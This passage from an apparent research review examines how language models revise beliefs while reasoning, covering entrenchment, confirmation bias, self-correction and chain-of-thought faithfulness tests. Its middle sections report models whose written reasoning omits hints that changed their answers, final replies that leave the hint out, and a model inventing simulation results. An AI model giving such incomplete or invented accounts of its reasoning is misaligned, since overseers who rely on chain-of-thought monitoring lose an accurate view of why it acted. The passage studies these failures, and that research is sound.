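Forecasting questions have answers, so He and colleagues could check whether steeper slopes went with worse predictions. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower is better, and always answering 0.5 gives a score of 0.25. On their fitted line for chain of thought, a slope of zero corresponds to a score slightly better than 0.25, and a slope of 0.04 corresponds to a score worse than 0.25.

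They describe this link as causal in places, which the data can't support. Each point on the line is one combination of model, prompt and method, and a prompt that forbids any mention of the other side could easily raise both the slope and the error. They do report that the link held up in regressions that controlled for such factors. For paper review, they concede they did not show a link between slope and accuracy. They plausibly attribute this to noise in acceptance decisions, but forecasting remains the only domain where a positive slope was shown to accompany worse answers.

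Even so, their plots show a small tendency for reasoning to move beliefs closer to the truth. An entrenched model can still benefit from reasoning if it finds enough good arguments along with the one-sided ones.

### What else could tilt the line

Suppose a model's first estimates are too cautious. Of the claims it first rates at 0.7, 75% turn out true, and of those it rates at 0.3, only 25% do. Reasoning that moves it from 0.7 to 0.75 and from 0.3 to 0.25 corrects the estimates exactly, yet the slope is still 0.25. The positive slope is a sign of incoherence, since a perfect Bayesian would have started at 0.75 and 0.25, but the incoherence comes from the first estimates, which the reasoning corrected.

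Some evidence suggests that models' first estimates are too cautious. In the small ProteinWorld problem, Gemma-4-31B gave the most likely protein far too low a probability until it could reason. If that change had happened within one answer, it would have raised the Martingale Score. The forecasting errors are evidence against this explanation, because justified sharpening should improve predictions, but steeper slopes went with worse predictions. The r/ChangeMyView results provide no such evidence against it, because there are no outcomes to check the probabilities against. Someone could settle the question for forecasting by taking all the claims that a model first rated near 0.7 and counting how many came true.

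The beliefs are ratings by another model, but noise in those ratings can't by itself explain the positive slopes, because random error in the first rating pushes the slope down. If a model's belief doesn't change but the judge happens to rate it too high at first, the next rating will probably be lower, and the belief will seem to fall. If the first rating is too low, the belief will seem to rise. This makes the slope negative, since higher first ratings tend to be followed by falls. If such errors made up a tenth of the variance in the first ratings, a model with no entrenchment would have a slope of about −0.10. The true slopes may therefore be larger than the observed ones.

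Systematic errors in the judge's ratings are harder to dismiss. The judge received the whole chain of reasoning at once and rated the model's belief at every step, including a starting belief before the first, so it had already seen the conclusion when it rated the start. Suppose a model starts every question at 0.5 and ends at 0.3 or 0.7, depending on what it finds. A judge that has seen the ending might rate the start at 0.48 when the belief falls and at 0.52 when it rises. These ratings would then predict the updates, and the slope would be positive even though the model made no error.

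The instructions also ask the judge for its own probability as an independent observer, not the confidence the text expresses, so the ratings may partly reflect how the text influenced GPT-4o. Three other models' ratings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.75 to 0.78, but those models could share both problems. Showing the judge one step at a time would at least remove the hindsight.

The slopes don't show whether the same models would have forecast better without reasoning, because He and colleagues compared chain of thought only with debate. An immediate answer has no steps and therefore no Martingale Score. He and colleagues also note that they studied how models engage with their own reasoning, not how models respond to outside evidence. Their findings are therefore compatible with those of Filbry and colleagues, whose models received experimental readings and moved by the right amount. A model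 might weigh a test result correctly and still be swayed by its own reasoning when it forms an opinion about a ceasefire.

### Where the lean takes effect

A lean could distort reasoning by making the text one-sided, or it could make the model ignore what the text supports. To separate the two, Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, split the process into a step from question to reasoning and a step from question and reasoning to answer. With *Q* for the question, *R* for the reasoning, *A* for the answer and *B* for the belief beforehand:

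$$P(A,R\mid Q,B)=P(R\mid Q,B)\times P(A\mid Q,R,B)$$

Wan and colleagues gave Mistral-7B, Llama3-8B and OLMo2-7B multiple-choice questions from six datasets, ranging from everyday common sense to algebra. The prior was the probability that a model gave each option without reasoning. They measured its strength by entropy, scaled from 0 to 1, with lower values meaning stronger beliefs. Two options at 0.50 each have an entropy of 1, while options at 0.99 and 0.01 have an entropy of about 0.08. They used a vote among four larger models to determine which option each piece of reasoning supported, then checked whether the small model chose that option.

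Wan and colleagues' main case is Mistral-7B on CommonsenseQA, a set of 1,221 questions about everyday life. When the model began with a strong belief, it wrote less, spent more of its text on the option it came to support, and gave fewer reasons against the others. Its reasoning also supported its initial answer more often. The more confident the model was in a wrong answer before reasoning, the lower its final accuracy was, but the rate at which it chose the option its reasoning supported changed much less. The drop in accuracy therefore came mostly from what the model wrote, and less from any failure to follow it. Wan and colleagues also found signs that the content of the reasoning had less influence on the answer when the initial belief was strong.

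These correlations use averages over groups of similar questions, which makes the relationship look stronger than it is for individual questions. A more serious problem is that a confident model should change its answer less often, and a model with no information that contradicts its first answer will keep it however fairly it reasons.

A swap between models comes closer to a real test, because the text no longer comes from the model that reads it. Wan and colleagues gave OLMo2-7B reasoning by Mistral-7B, and the reverse, on questions where the reader's own first answer differed from the one the reasoning supported:

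| Dataset | Reader | Followed the reasoning, strong prior | Followed the reasoning, weak prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | OLMo2-7B | 50% | 78% |
| CommonsenseQA | Mistral-7B | 51% | 83% |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | OLMo2-7B | 42% | 57% |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | Mistral-7B | 38% | 70% |

Bayes' rule predicts the difference between strong and weak priors. Suppose an argument is ten times as probable if option B is right. A reader with odds of 19 to 1 on option A still favours A afterwards, at 1.9 to 1, while a reader with odds of 1.5 to 1 on A switches to B. Both updates follow Bayes' rule. Resisting may even have been right in many of these cases, since Mistral-7B got 31% of the CommonsenseQA questions wrong with reasoning. The last column has better evidence of stubbornness, because readers with weak priors still rejected 17% to 43% of the arguments, even though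 the researchers had kept only reasoning they judged sufficient to reach an answer.

Reasoning raised accuracy in 16 of the 18 combinations of model and dataset. Both exceptions were small losses by Mistral-7B, the model with the strongest priors. Its accuracy fell from 0.711 to 0.690 on CommonsenseQA and from 0.804 to 0.796 on a test of physical common sense, but rose from 0.217 to 0.343 on algebra. This pattern could reflect entrenchment, or simply that algebra needs working out in a way that common-sense questions don't. The experiments tested small models reasoning in a single pass, and Wan and colleagues note that this leaves out models trained to go back and reconsider.

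### Wrong first answers that survive

Newer models give up many of their first errors, though far from all. In *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, Shen and Yao (2026) had two Qwen models answer questions directly and then solve the same questions with full written reasoning. They used 350 questions from MMLU-Pro, which covers 14 academic subjects; 279 from DetectBench, where the model must piece together implicit clues; and 200 from MuSR, which asks about stories.

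| Dataset | Qwen3-8B: first answer wrong | Of these, same wrong answer after reasoning | Qwen3-Next-80B: first answer wrong | Of these, same wrong answer after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 52.3% | 26.2% | 41.4% | 32.4% |
| DetectBench | 43.5% | 35.5% | 39.1% | 34.9% |
| MuSR | 42.0% | 61.9% | 37.5% | 58.7% |

The larger model made fewer errors at first but was not consistently better at dropping them. Errors persisted most often on MuSR, where reasoning helped little overall. Qwen3-8B got 58% of MuSR questions right when it answered immediately and 60% when it reasoned first, compared with 48% and 71% on MMLU-Pro.

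Shen and Yao conclude that reasoning can elaborate an existing error without supplying the independent evidence needed to overturn it. But an error can survive without the reasoning having defended it, since a model that lacks a fact or misreads a story will tend to repeat its mistake. In another test, Shen and Yao sampled 20 separate reasoned answers to each question. Where the majority was wrong, the wrong answers were often all the same option. An initial lean toward that option would produce this pattern, but so would a gap in knowledge. Distinguishing the two requires changing the model's first guess while keeping the question the same.

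Dang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The First Impression Problem*, did change it, though they looked more at the length of the reasoning than at the answer. They first had reasoning-trained models guess without reasoning, 64 times per question, by closing the reasoning block before it began. On the 2024 AIME competition, DeepSeek R1's most common guess was right on 3.3% of problems, and its answer after reasoning was right on 76.7%. For QwQ-32B, another reasoning-trained model, the figures were 0% and 73.3%. So nearly every correct answer replaced a wrong first guess, which contradicts a strong version of the entrenchment argument.

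The guess still affected how long the models reasoned. They wrote 21% to 43% more when it was far from the answer their reasoning reached. On one problem, R1's guesses were around 20, and it kept checking after its reasoning soon reached the correct answer, 211. Dang and colleagues deleted the question as soon as a smaller model reached its first answer, so that the question could no longer prompt the old guess. The reasoning after that point shrank by 31% to 53%, while accuracy stayed about the same or rose slightly. Training the model to make wrong guesses increased its checking, while training it to make accurate ones reduced it. An initial guess can therefore influence the reasoning for thousands of tokens without becoming the final answer, at least in mathematics, where the model can verify each step.

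Models may also stick with their latest answer instead of their first. Shen and Yao took cases where Qwen3-8B had been confident of one answer partway through its reasoning but finished with another. They then asked it to choose between the two without saying which was which. It chose the final answer in 98% of cases on MuSR and 95% on MMLU-Pro. When only the earlier answer was right, it chose that answer 0% of the time on MuSR and 7% on MMLU-Pro. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only 43 disagreements on MuSR and 61 on MMLU-Pro, but the direction is clear.

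A panel of three other models did almost the same, so the effect isn't explained by a model favouring its own work. When shown both full chains of reasoning, the panel picked the final answer in 93% and 92% of cases. When shown summaries of equal length, it did so in only 70% and 62%. Long arguments evidently persuade any model that reads them. The same weakness could affect the Martingale ratings, where GPT-4o scored arguments that grew longer at every step. If its ratings drifted towards whichever side the text took, they would produce a positive slope.

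### New information in the middle of reasoning

In all of these experiments, the model receives its information at the start. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (Wu, Miroyan and colleagues, 2025) inserted new information while the model was still reasoning, so it is the most direct test here of whether unfinished reasoning interferes with the model's use of new evidence.

For mathematics, Wu and colleagues changed a condition in a problem, such as the value of a variable, and let the model start on the altered version. At a set point between 10% and 90% of the usual reasoning length, they inserted an update that restored the original condition. For programming, the update changed the starter code or added constraints or test cases. The right answer always depended on the update, and they warned the model in the system prompt that updates might come. The main experiments used Qwen3-8B,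 GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral-Small-1.2. To check for memorised answers, they also ran the altered problems without any update, and the models almost never gave the original answers.

Accuracy fell by up to 60% when the update came late. For updates that arrived 30% of the way through, GPT-5 labelled about 80% of the resulting errors as involving what Wu and colleagues call self-doubt. The name is slightly misleading, because the doubt is about the update. In one programming task, the original range for a jury's scores was 0 to *y*, and the update corrected it to 1 to *y*. The model quoted the correction, objected that the problem statement had given 0, and went back and forth between the two. In other cases, models continued with the original condition as if there had been no update. GPT-OSS-20B rarely did this.

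A coherent reasoner would have switched completely, since the update settles the matter. But the models may have failed to switch more because the update's source was unclear than because they were defending their own conclusions. The update appeared inside the model's own reasoning, where users don't normally write. When Wu and colleagues added a few sentences in the model's voice saying it had verified that the update came from the user, the problem disappeared on two easier mathematics sets, GSM8K and MATH-500. Putting the update in a separate user message also worked better than inserting it into the reasoning without those sentences.

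On AIME and the programming tasks, the added sentences closed only part of the gap, and accuracy still generally fell as the update came later. Distrust of the source can't easily explain the rest of the gap. The text before the update contains pages of work based on the old condition, and the model has to find every step that depended on it. This is a kind of entrenchment, but it comes from unfinished work, not from a preference for one side. Its severity also varies by model and task. On the programming problems, GPT-OSS-20B with the added sentences did about equally well regardless of when the update arrived.

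## The case that the written reasoning does not report the update

Written reasoning that leaves out the cause of a revision can mislead its reader even when the final probability is right. A doctor might mention a hunch that the throat patient's infection is bacterial. If the hunch affects the model's answer but the written reasoning mentions only the test result, she may take the answer as independent support for her hunch and count her own opinion twice.

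### How the hint test works

Researchers usually check for such omissions by planting a cause and seeing whether the written reasoning mentions it. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to an option other than its first answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours C. They keep only the questions on which the model switched to the hinted option. A person or another model then reads the reasoning for each question and judges whether it acknowledges the hint's influence. The faithfulness rate is the share of these cases in which it does.

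Suppose a researcher asks a model 400 questions, and its answer changes to the hinted option on 100 of them. If the written reasoning acknowledges the hint in 40 of those 100 cases, the acknowledgement rate is 40%.

However, some of the 100 answers might have changed anyway, because models usually sample their answers with some randomness. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on 198 graduate-level science questions without any hint. The model got 52 wrong the first time, and 16 of those right the second time. If a hint had pointed to the correct answers on the second run, all 16 changes would have looked like effects of the hint, even though the model would have had no such effect to report in its reasoning.

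To correct for this, the researcher can ask the 400 questions again without the hint and count how many answers move to the same options by chance. Say 20 do. The hint then accounts for at least 80 of the 100 moves. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, use this quantity, which epidemiologists call the excess fraction:

$$R=\frac{p_{\text{hint}}-p_{\text{no hint}}}{p_{\text{hint}}}=\frac{0.25-0.05}{0.25}=0.80$$

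The correction divides the share of texts that acknowledge the influence by *R*, giving 0.40/0.80 = 0.50. This rate could still be too high, because the hint may also have influenced some of the answers that would have changed without it.

Choosing questions carefully makes the model less likely to match the hint by chance. *CRoS* (2026) uses open-ended questions that the model answers correctly without a hint, then adds a hint that suggests a wrong answer. If the model switches to that wrong answer, it probably got it from the hint.

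### Results from 2023 to 2026

Turpin and colleagues introduced the test in 2023, using chain-of-thought prompting. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they added biasing features to prompts, such as a pattern in the position of the right answers or an answer attributed to an authority. These features influenced the models' answers, but the reasoning never mentioned them.

In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to reasoning-trained models, using six kinds of hint. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that influenced it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that acknowledged it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. Chen and colleagues corrected for guessing by assuming that a model was equally likely to guess any option. METR objects that a model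 that can rule out two of four options will guess right half the time, so the correction may be too small.

Young then tested 12 open-weight reasoning models (those whose weights anyone can download) on 498 multiple-choice questions. Every hint pointed to a wrong option. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each text depended on the hint. A second method searched the texts for telltale phrases, such as "professor believes", and sent only those without such phrases to a panel of three other models.

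| Hint | Answers that moved to it | Acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, by phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose this option before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours it | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Question metadata lists it as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| An automated grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took it from the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
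| All five | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

By Claude Sonnet 4's count, the models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Size explained little of the difference.

How often models appear to acknowledge a hint depends heavily on the judge. The professor's opinion was the most acknowledged hint by one method and the second least acknowledged by the other. This reversal contradicts Young's claim that relative rankings stay stable between the two methods, as does the case of Qwen3.5-27B, which ranks first of the 12 models by phrases and panel and seventh by Claude Sonnet 4. The question put to Claude Sonnet 4 is the better one for belief revision, because a text that mentions the professor and then argues for C on other grounds hasn't reported why the answer changed. But Young checked the two methods only against each other, not against human labels,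 so the exact rates deserve little weight.

Young also did not correct for answers that moved to the target by chance. A sixth hint, which added no words and only reordered the options so that the target came first, allows a rough estimate of the effect. Under that hint, answers moved to the target in 186 of about 6,000 runs. If chance produced 186 of the moves under each of the other hints too, the rate for the model's supposed earlier choice would rise from 35.5% to about 50%, and the rate for the stolen answer from 79.4% to about 84%. The gap between the two rates would narrow but remain large.

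DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate was 74.8% in Young's study and 39% in the Anthropic study. The difference isn't good evidence of progress, because Young's hints were more explicit, the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the provider may have updated the model.

Many users see only the final reply, which mentioned hints far less often than the reasoning did. A keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the replies. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young describes this as suppression. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked the model to select one option, so a brief reply could leave out the hint along with every other reason.

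The test is harder to run when models ignore hints, because that leaves few cases from which to judge their explanations. METR found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without special prompting, ignored many hints more than 85% of the time, and it reports that Anthropic had similar trouble when evaluating the later Claude Opus 4. METR expects the problem to persist. A low rate of hint use may still be a good sign about how a model revises its beliefs.

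### What an omission looks like

Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, describe an algebra question that Llama-3.1-8B answered E without a hint. When given a hint pointing to B, the model wrote a coherent derivation of B and never mentioned the hint. They say a reader couldn't distinguish this text from genuine reasoning.

The written reasoning might even be genuine, since B was the correct answer and the model could have solved the problem on its second attempt, as Claude did with 16 of its 52 errors. One pair of answers can't show whether it is, so the test needs many questions and a correction for chance.

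Judges also struggle to spot unfaithful texts without knowing what influenced the model. Angdembay and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini score 1,303 reasoning texts that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful. Given one text of each kind, it would rate the unfaithful one as more suspicious 83% of the time if both answers were correct, but only 68% of the time if both were wrong. Guessing would achieve 50%. About 69% of the unfaithful texts accompanied wrong answers, the group on which the judge did worse.

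### Three requirements for a faithful text

*The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, an essay critical of how people use the early results, grants that the experiments by Turpin and colleagues rule out a simple account in which the question affects the answer only through the written reasoning. The answers changed while the reasoning stayed roughly the same, so the question must have affected the answer in some other way.

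Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) generalize this idea in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*. They call the prompt *P*, the written reasoning *C* and the answer *A*. Information travels from *P* to *C* to *A* in faithful reasoning, but in unfaithful reasoning some of it goes straight from *P* to *A*. They set three requirements, which the throat patient's case can illustrate.

A text is sufficient if it determines the answer. Formally, this means that the entropy H(*A*|*C*), the uncertainty about the answer that remains after reading the text, is low. If the model writes that the prior odds are 3 to 7, multiplies them by 4 and converts the result to a probability, a reader can predict that it will answer 0.63. If it writes only that it has weighed the test carefully, the answer could be almost any probability.

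Written reasoning is complete if someone who has read it would learn nothing more about the answer from the prompt. Formally, the conditional mutual information between the prompt and the answer given the reasoning, I(*P*;*A*|*C*), is close to zero. Suppose the model writes the same vague paragraph whether or not the doctor mentions her hunch, but answers 0.63 without it and 0.90 with it. The paragraph is incomplete because a reader needs the prompt to know which number will follow.

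Necessity means the answer depends causally on the text. If someone changes the likelihood ratio in the worked calculation from 4 to 2, the answer should fall to about 0.46. If it stays at 0.63, the answer didn't depend on that calculation.

Under the formal definitions, the three properties are not quite logically independent, although Jia and colleagues say they are. The prompt can't remove more uncertainty about the answer than the text has left, so I(*P*;*A*|*C*) can never exceed H(*A*|*C*), and a fully sufficient text is automatically complete. In practice, a text can still be rated sufficient without being complete, because Jia and colleagues measure sufficiency with an outside model. That model might confidently infer 0.63 from a text whose writer goes on to answer 0.90.

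A text can also meet all three requirements and still leave out what caused the revision. For example, the doctor's hunch might lead the model to write that the test is highly reliable and that viral infections are rare this month, and then to calculate 0.90 from those claims. The text determines the answer, the prompt adds nothing further, and changing the text would change the answer, but the text never mentions the hunch. The account is therefore much better at detecting influence that bypasses the reasoning than influence that distorts it.

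Jia and colleagues measure how much an answer depends on the prompt and the text by calculating how strongly it responds to small changes in each token's numerical representation. They tested this on questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint 89.4% of the time and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B 54.3%, according to four judge models. The sensitivity measures and the entropy measure also ranked Qwen3-8B as more faithful, while one of the alternatives they tried reversed the order. This is only modest support, since a random ranking of two models would be right half the time.

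In their training experiments, a change in training made a model more likely to report an influence on its answers but no better at resisting it. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics without hints, once in the ordinary way and once so that only the reasoning tokens contributed directly to changes in the weights. When they later added wrong hints, both versions followed them about equally often. As ordinary training went on, the written reasoning became less likely to reflect the hint. With the modified training, about 90% of the reasoning texts reflected it at least implicitly, so readers could more often see why the model had gone wrong.

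### Silence about a hint

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test confuses an unfaithful text with an incomplete one. A model performs a huge number of calculations in parallel, so a few paragraphs must leave most of them out. A text that omits the professor may still describe reasoning the model used.

They ran the standard test on three small models and found, as others had, that at least 80% of the texts failed. They then applied other tests to those failures, with mixed results. In one, they replaced the reasoning with three dots and checked whether the answer changed. With the professor hint, the answer changed in roughly 20% to 40% of cases for Llama-3.2-3B and mostly in fewer than 20% for the other two models, so by this measure most of the reasoning was dispensable.

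Another test gave more favourable results. Zaman and Srivastava trained a model to forget one reasoning step at a time and checked whether its immediate answer changed. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the texts they could examine had a step that changed the answer when forgotten. But a text passes if it has just one such step. Because the model answers without reasoning, the test also measures only whether the step matches knowledge in the model's weights, not whether writing the step changed the answer.

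Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many texts per question and calculated the chance that at least one of *k* texts would mention the hint. With the professor hint, this chance reached nearly 90% for Gemma-3-4B at *k* = 16. They take the rise as a sign that models leave out the hint for lack of space. But the chance would rise with *k* for any model that occasionally mentions the hint. If each text had only a 13% chance of mentioning it, the chance for sixteen texts would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%, and a user who read one text would see no mention of the hint 87% of the time. Extra samples made little difference for hints in metadata or in a visual pattern.

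Zaman and Srivastava's best argument is their causal finding that part of a hint's influence on the answer passes through the reasoning even when the text doesn't mention the hint. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* gives a plausible account of how this happens. Reasoning involves many small choices, such as which option to examine first or when to stop checking, and a hint can nudge each of them while every sentence remains plausible. On this view, the text helps produce the answer but is a poor guide to why the model reached that answer rather than another. In the version of their paper published in 2026, Zaman and Srivastava claim only that missing hint words don't by themselves prove unfaithfulness, and the evidence supports that much.

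### Tasks that need written reasoning

A model can process "the professor thinks it's C" in a single pass through its network, so it doesn't need to write about the professor. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues therefore argued in 2025 that earlier failures to mention such hints came from tasks that didn't require written reasoning. As Bürger and colleagues summarise the argument, the text in such tasks can be a rationalisation of an answer the model has already computed. The text should reveal more when the model can't reach its answer without writing.

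METR tested this with clues that models had to decipher. One clue gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. To rule out lucky guesses, METR used mathematics problems with whole-number answers that each model had failed in all ten attempts. It also measured how often a model could decipher each clue without written reasoning. In 21,272 runs with clues that models could not decipher without written reasoning, METR found only three in which the reasoning plausibly neither showed the main steps nor mentioned the clue.

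That number comes from a lenient definition of faithfulness. METR would pass a text in which the model claims to have seen in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, and then correctly works through the rest of the clue, even though the model gives a false account of where the steps came from. When METR required the text to acknowledge the clue, models weren't reliably faithful even on complex clues. Written reasoning that a model needs may therefore show how it calculated an answer without showing what prompted the calculation.

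An observer can often infer the cause from the reasoning anyway. METR gave OpenAI's o3 the problem and the reasoning, but not the clue, and asked whether the model that wrote the reasoning had used one. o3 correctly classified 99.3% of the runs with a clue and 96.2% of those without. The two sets of runs had different problems and prompts, which may have made the task easier. METR had also told the models forcefully to use the clues, and many of the clues were similar.

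If the argument is right, written reasoning will be most informative about belief revision when the update takes real calculation, as in ProteinWorld. Even there, it can describe work the model never did, as when Gemini invented simulation results.

### From hints to real evidence

Some hints are evidence. Suppose a professor is right 75% of the time on four-option questions and spreads her errors evenly. She names C with probability 0.75 if C is right and about 0.083 if it's wrong, a likelihood ratio of 9. A model that gave C a probability of 0.10 should then raise it to 0.50. In Young's experiment the professor was always wrong, but the models had no information indicating that, so some of the switches may have been coherent. A genuine answer key would justify a much larger change, and the order of the options would justify none. The hint test records only whether the answer changed and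 whether the reason appears in the text, so it doesn't measure these differences.

Hints also state an answer outright, while a symptom or test result usually has to be combined with other facts. To test this second kind of evidence, Bürger and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B patient records with 22 attributes and asked it to choose among ten thyroid conditions. They deleted the sentence containing one attribute, such as the patient's sex, and measured how much less often the model reached the correct diagnosis. They sampled up to 2,000 answers with reasoning for each version of a record.

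To exclude rationalisation, one study looked at cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without reasoning. On average, the patient's sex still influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses, and an entry called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. A judge model almost never found that the reasoning used either one beyond repeating it from the record. In a second medical dataset, the reasoning also under-reported the influence of sex and age.

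Bürger and colleagues then tested whether an attribute influenced the answer directly or through the written reasoning. They kept the reasoning the model had written when the record lacked the attribute, added the attribute to the record, and had the model answer at the point where its answer had first settled. This reproduced only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry. Most of the influence therefore came from changes in what the model wrote, even though it didn't cite the attribute as a reason. The hint experiments suggested the same kind of nudging, and here ordinary medical facts produced it.

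It also shows that necessary reasoning isn't always faithful. Bürger and colleagues reconcile this with the earlier results by distinguishing reasoning that is necessary for the answer from reasoning that is necessary for a particular fact. A model has to work through METR's Latin phrase step by step, but a patient's sex can slightly influence many steps that are mainly about something else. They predict that the text will become informative when a fact requires a long enough series of steps devoted to it, but they haven't tested this yet. Their largest model had 31 billion parameters, and a model could raise its score on their measure by calling every attribute influential.

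The thyroid experiment doesn't show whether the model gave the patient's sex the right weight. ProteinWorld could test both whether an update is the right size and whether the written reasoning reports it. A researcher could delete one experimental reading, compare the change in the model's probabilities with the change in the oracle's, and check whether the written reasoning accurately reports how much that reading changed the model's probabilities.

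## Whether prompting, training or longer reasoning makes the difference

Researchers have used the word "reasoning" for several different things in experiments so far. He and colleagues prompted models to write out their thoughts. Filbry and colleagues and Sadhu and colleagues switched on a mode that developers had trained into the model, which also gave it many more tokens. If a model revises its beliefs better, the cause could be the request to reason, the training or the extra tokens. Or models may mostly lack practice at updating, and a developer could provide that practice without any reasoning text.

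### Asking for reasoning

The prompt is the easiest thing to change. In 2024, Wilie and colleagues tested different prompts on Belief-R, a set of 1,744 problems like the one about the essay and the library. Larger models usually draw the right conclusion from the first two premises. After the third premise, they should withdraw that conclusion in 1,074 problems and keep it in the other 670. Wilie and colleagues used GPT-4 models to write the premises and kept only the problems on which at least four of five annotators agreed.

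They report accuracy on the two groups separately, then average the two figures. A model that never withdraws a conclusion gets 0% on updating and 100% on maintaining, so it averages 50%, as does a model that always withdraws. A model therefore has to score above 50% to show any ability to tell the two kinds of premise apart.

| Model | Updating, direct → chain of thought | Maintaining, direct → chain of thought | Average, direct | Average, chain of thought | Average, plan first |
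|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 11% → 13% | 92% → 89% | 51.5% | 51.0% | 50.4% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 35% → 27% | 37% → 35% | 36.0% | 31.1% | 48.6% |
| Command R | 12% → 11% | 80% → 81% | 46.3% | 46.3% | 44.6% |
| Command R+ | 14% → 15% | 76% → 78% | 44.7% | 46.2% | 39.2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 9% → 14% | 89% → 84% | 49.0% | 48.6% | 48.1% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 20% → 22% | 83% → 81% | 51.2% | 51.4% | 50.3% |
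| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15% → 20% | 55% → 65% | 34.9% | 42.9% | 42.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 17% → 14% | 87% → 88% | 51.7% | 50.7% | 50.7% |

The eight models averaged 45.7% with direct answers, 46.0% with chain of thought and 46.9% with a prompt to make a plan and then carry it out. No model scored above 51.7% with any prompt, so all of them did about as well as a model that never revises, or worse.

The only large gains came from Mixtral and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which started far below 50%. A model scores that low only if it revises in the wrong places, chooses the opposite of its conclusion, or breaks the answer format, which Wilie and colleagues counted as an error. The better prompts may simply have produced more usable answers.

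Good reasoning could also lower the score. The question is what "necessarily had to follow" from the premises, so a model that works through them carefully might keep the original conclusion, which still follows under strict logic. Both reasoning prompts made GPT-4 Turbo worse at updating and better at maintaining, which fits this explanation, but the changes are small.

These results show that asking for written reasoning wasn't enough for the models of 2024, none of which had been trained in long reasoning. Similarly, the critical-thinking prompt that He and colleagues tried barely reduced entrenchment. These findings don't show that written reasoning is useless for revision, though.

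### Training a model to reason

Training seems to change what a model does after it makes a mistake. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) compared thinking models with instruction-tuned models, which developers train to follow requests but not to reason at length. The study collected 15,282 responses from 15 open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. The instruction-tuned models also got chain-of-thought prompts on benchmarks that had them, so the study comes closer to comparing training with prompting than turning reasoning on and off does.

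GPT-4o read each response and marked failures such as invalid inferences, factual errors and skipped steps. Nyandwi and colleagues then calculated how often a model still reached the right answer:

$$\text{Recovery rate}=P(\text{correct answer}\mid\text{at least one failure})$$

| Benchmark | Recovery, thinking models | Recovery, instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 40.8% | 17.8% |
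| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 16.8% | 6.3% |
| VisualPuzzles (puzzles in images) | 23.0% | 8.4% |
| MathVista (mathematics with images) | 45.9% | 47.5% |
| MMMU (academic subjects with images) | 32.9% | 33.8% |
| LogiQA2 (logical arguments) | 11.1% | 24.5% |

On MMLU-Pro, the thinking models made logical errors in 51.1% of responses, compared with 41.4% for the other models, but they recovered more often. On MathVista and MMMU, they recovered about equally often and did better by making fewer errors. When GPT-4o found no failure, both kinds of model were right 96% to 99% of the time.

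Abandoning a bad intermediate conclusion is a form of belief revision. The thinking models corrected themselves in roughly 21% to 55% of responses, depending on the benchmark, compared with 3% to 15% for the other models. Among responses with a failure, those that included a self-correction were right 39 percentage points more often. Easy questions don't explain this connection, because it also appeared across attempts at the same problem. Nyandwi and colleagues had two versions of Qwen3-4B answer each of 250 mathematics problems eight times. The thinking version was right 27 percentage points more often in attempts where it corrected itself than in its other attempts at the same problem, while the difference for the instruction-tuned version was 8 points. A model that used its reasoning only to defend its first idea wouldn't produce this pattern.

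LogiQA2 is the exception. The instruction-tuned models answered 58.4% of its questions correctly, compared with 54.1% for the thinking models. They also took shortcuts more often, in 34.2% of responses compared with 20.3%. Nyandwi and colleagues conclude that quickly recognizing an argument's structure helps on this test, and that longer reasoning can interfere.

Their recovery figures for LogiQA2 are harder to interpret, because the list of failures includes shortcuts and "lucky guesses", meaning right answers from wrong reasoning. Every lucky guess therefore counts as a recovery, although the model never corrected anything, and so does every case where a model skips a step and gets the right answer. The higher rate of the instruction-tuned models may just reflect shortcuts that worked. The same problem affects the other benchmarks to some extent, so the evidence on self-correction is more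 convincing than the recovery rates.

The habit of self-correction doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Nyandwi and colleagues tested two versions of the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-3 that share a base model and had so far been trained only to imitate example responses. The version trained on reasoning examples corrected itself in 34.5% of responses, compared with 1.0% for the other.

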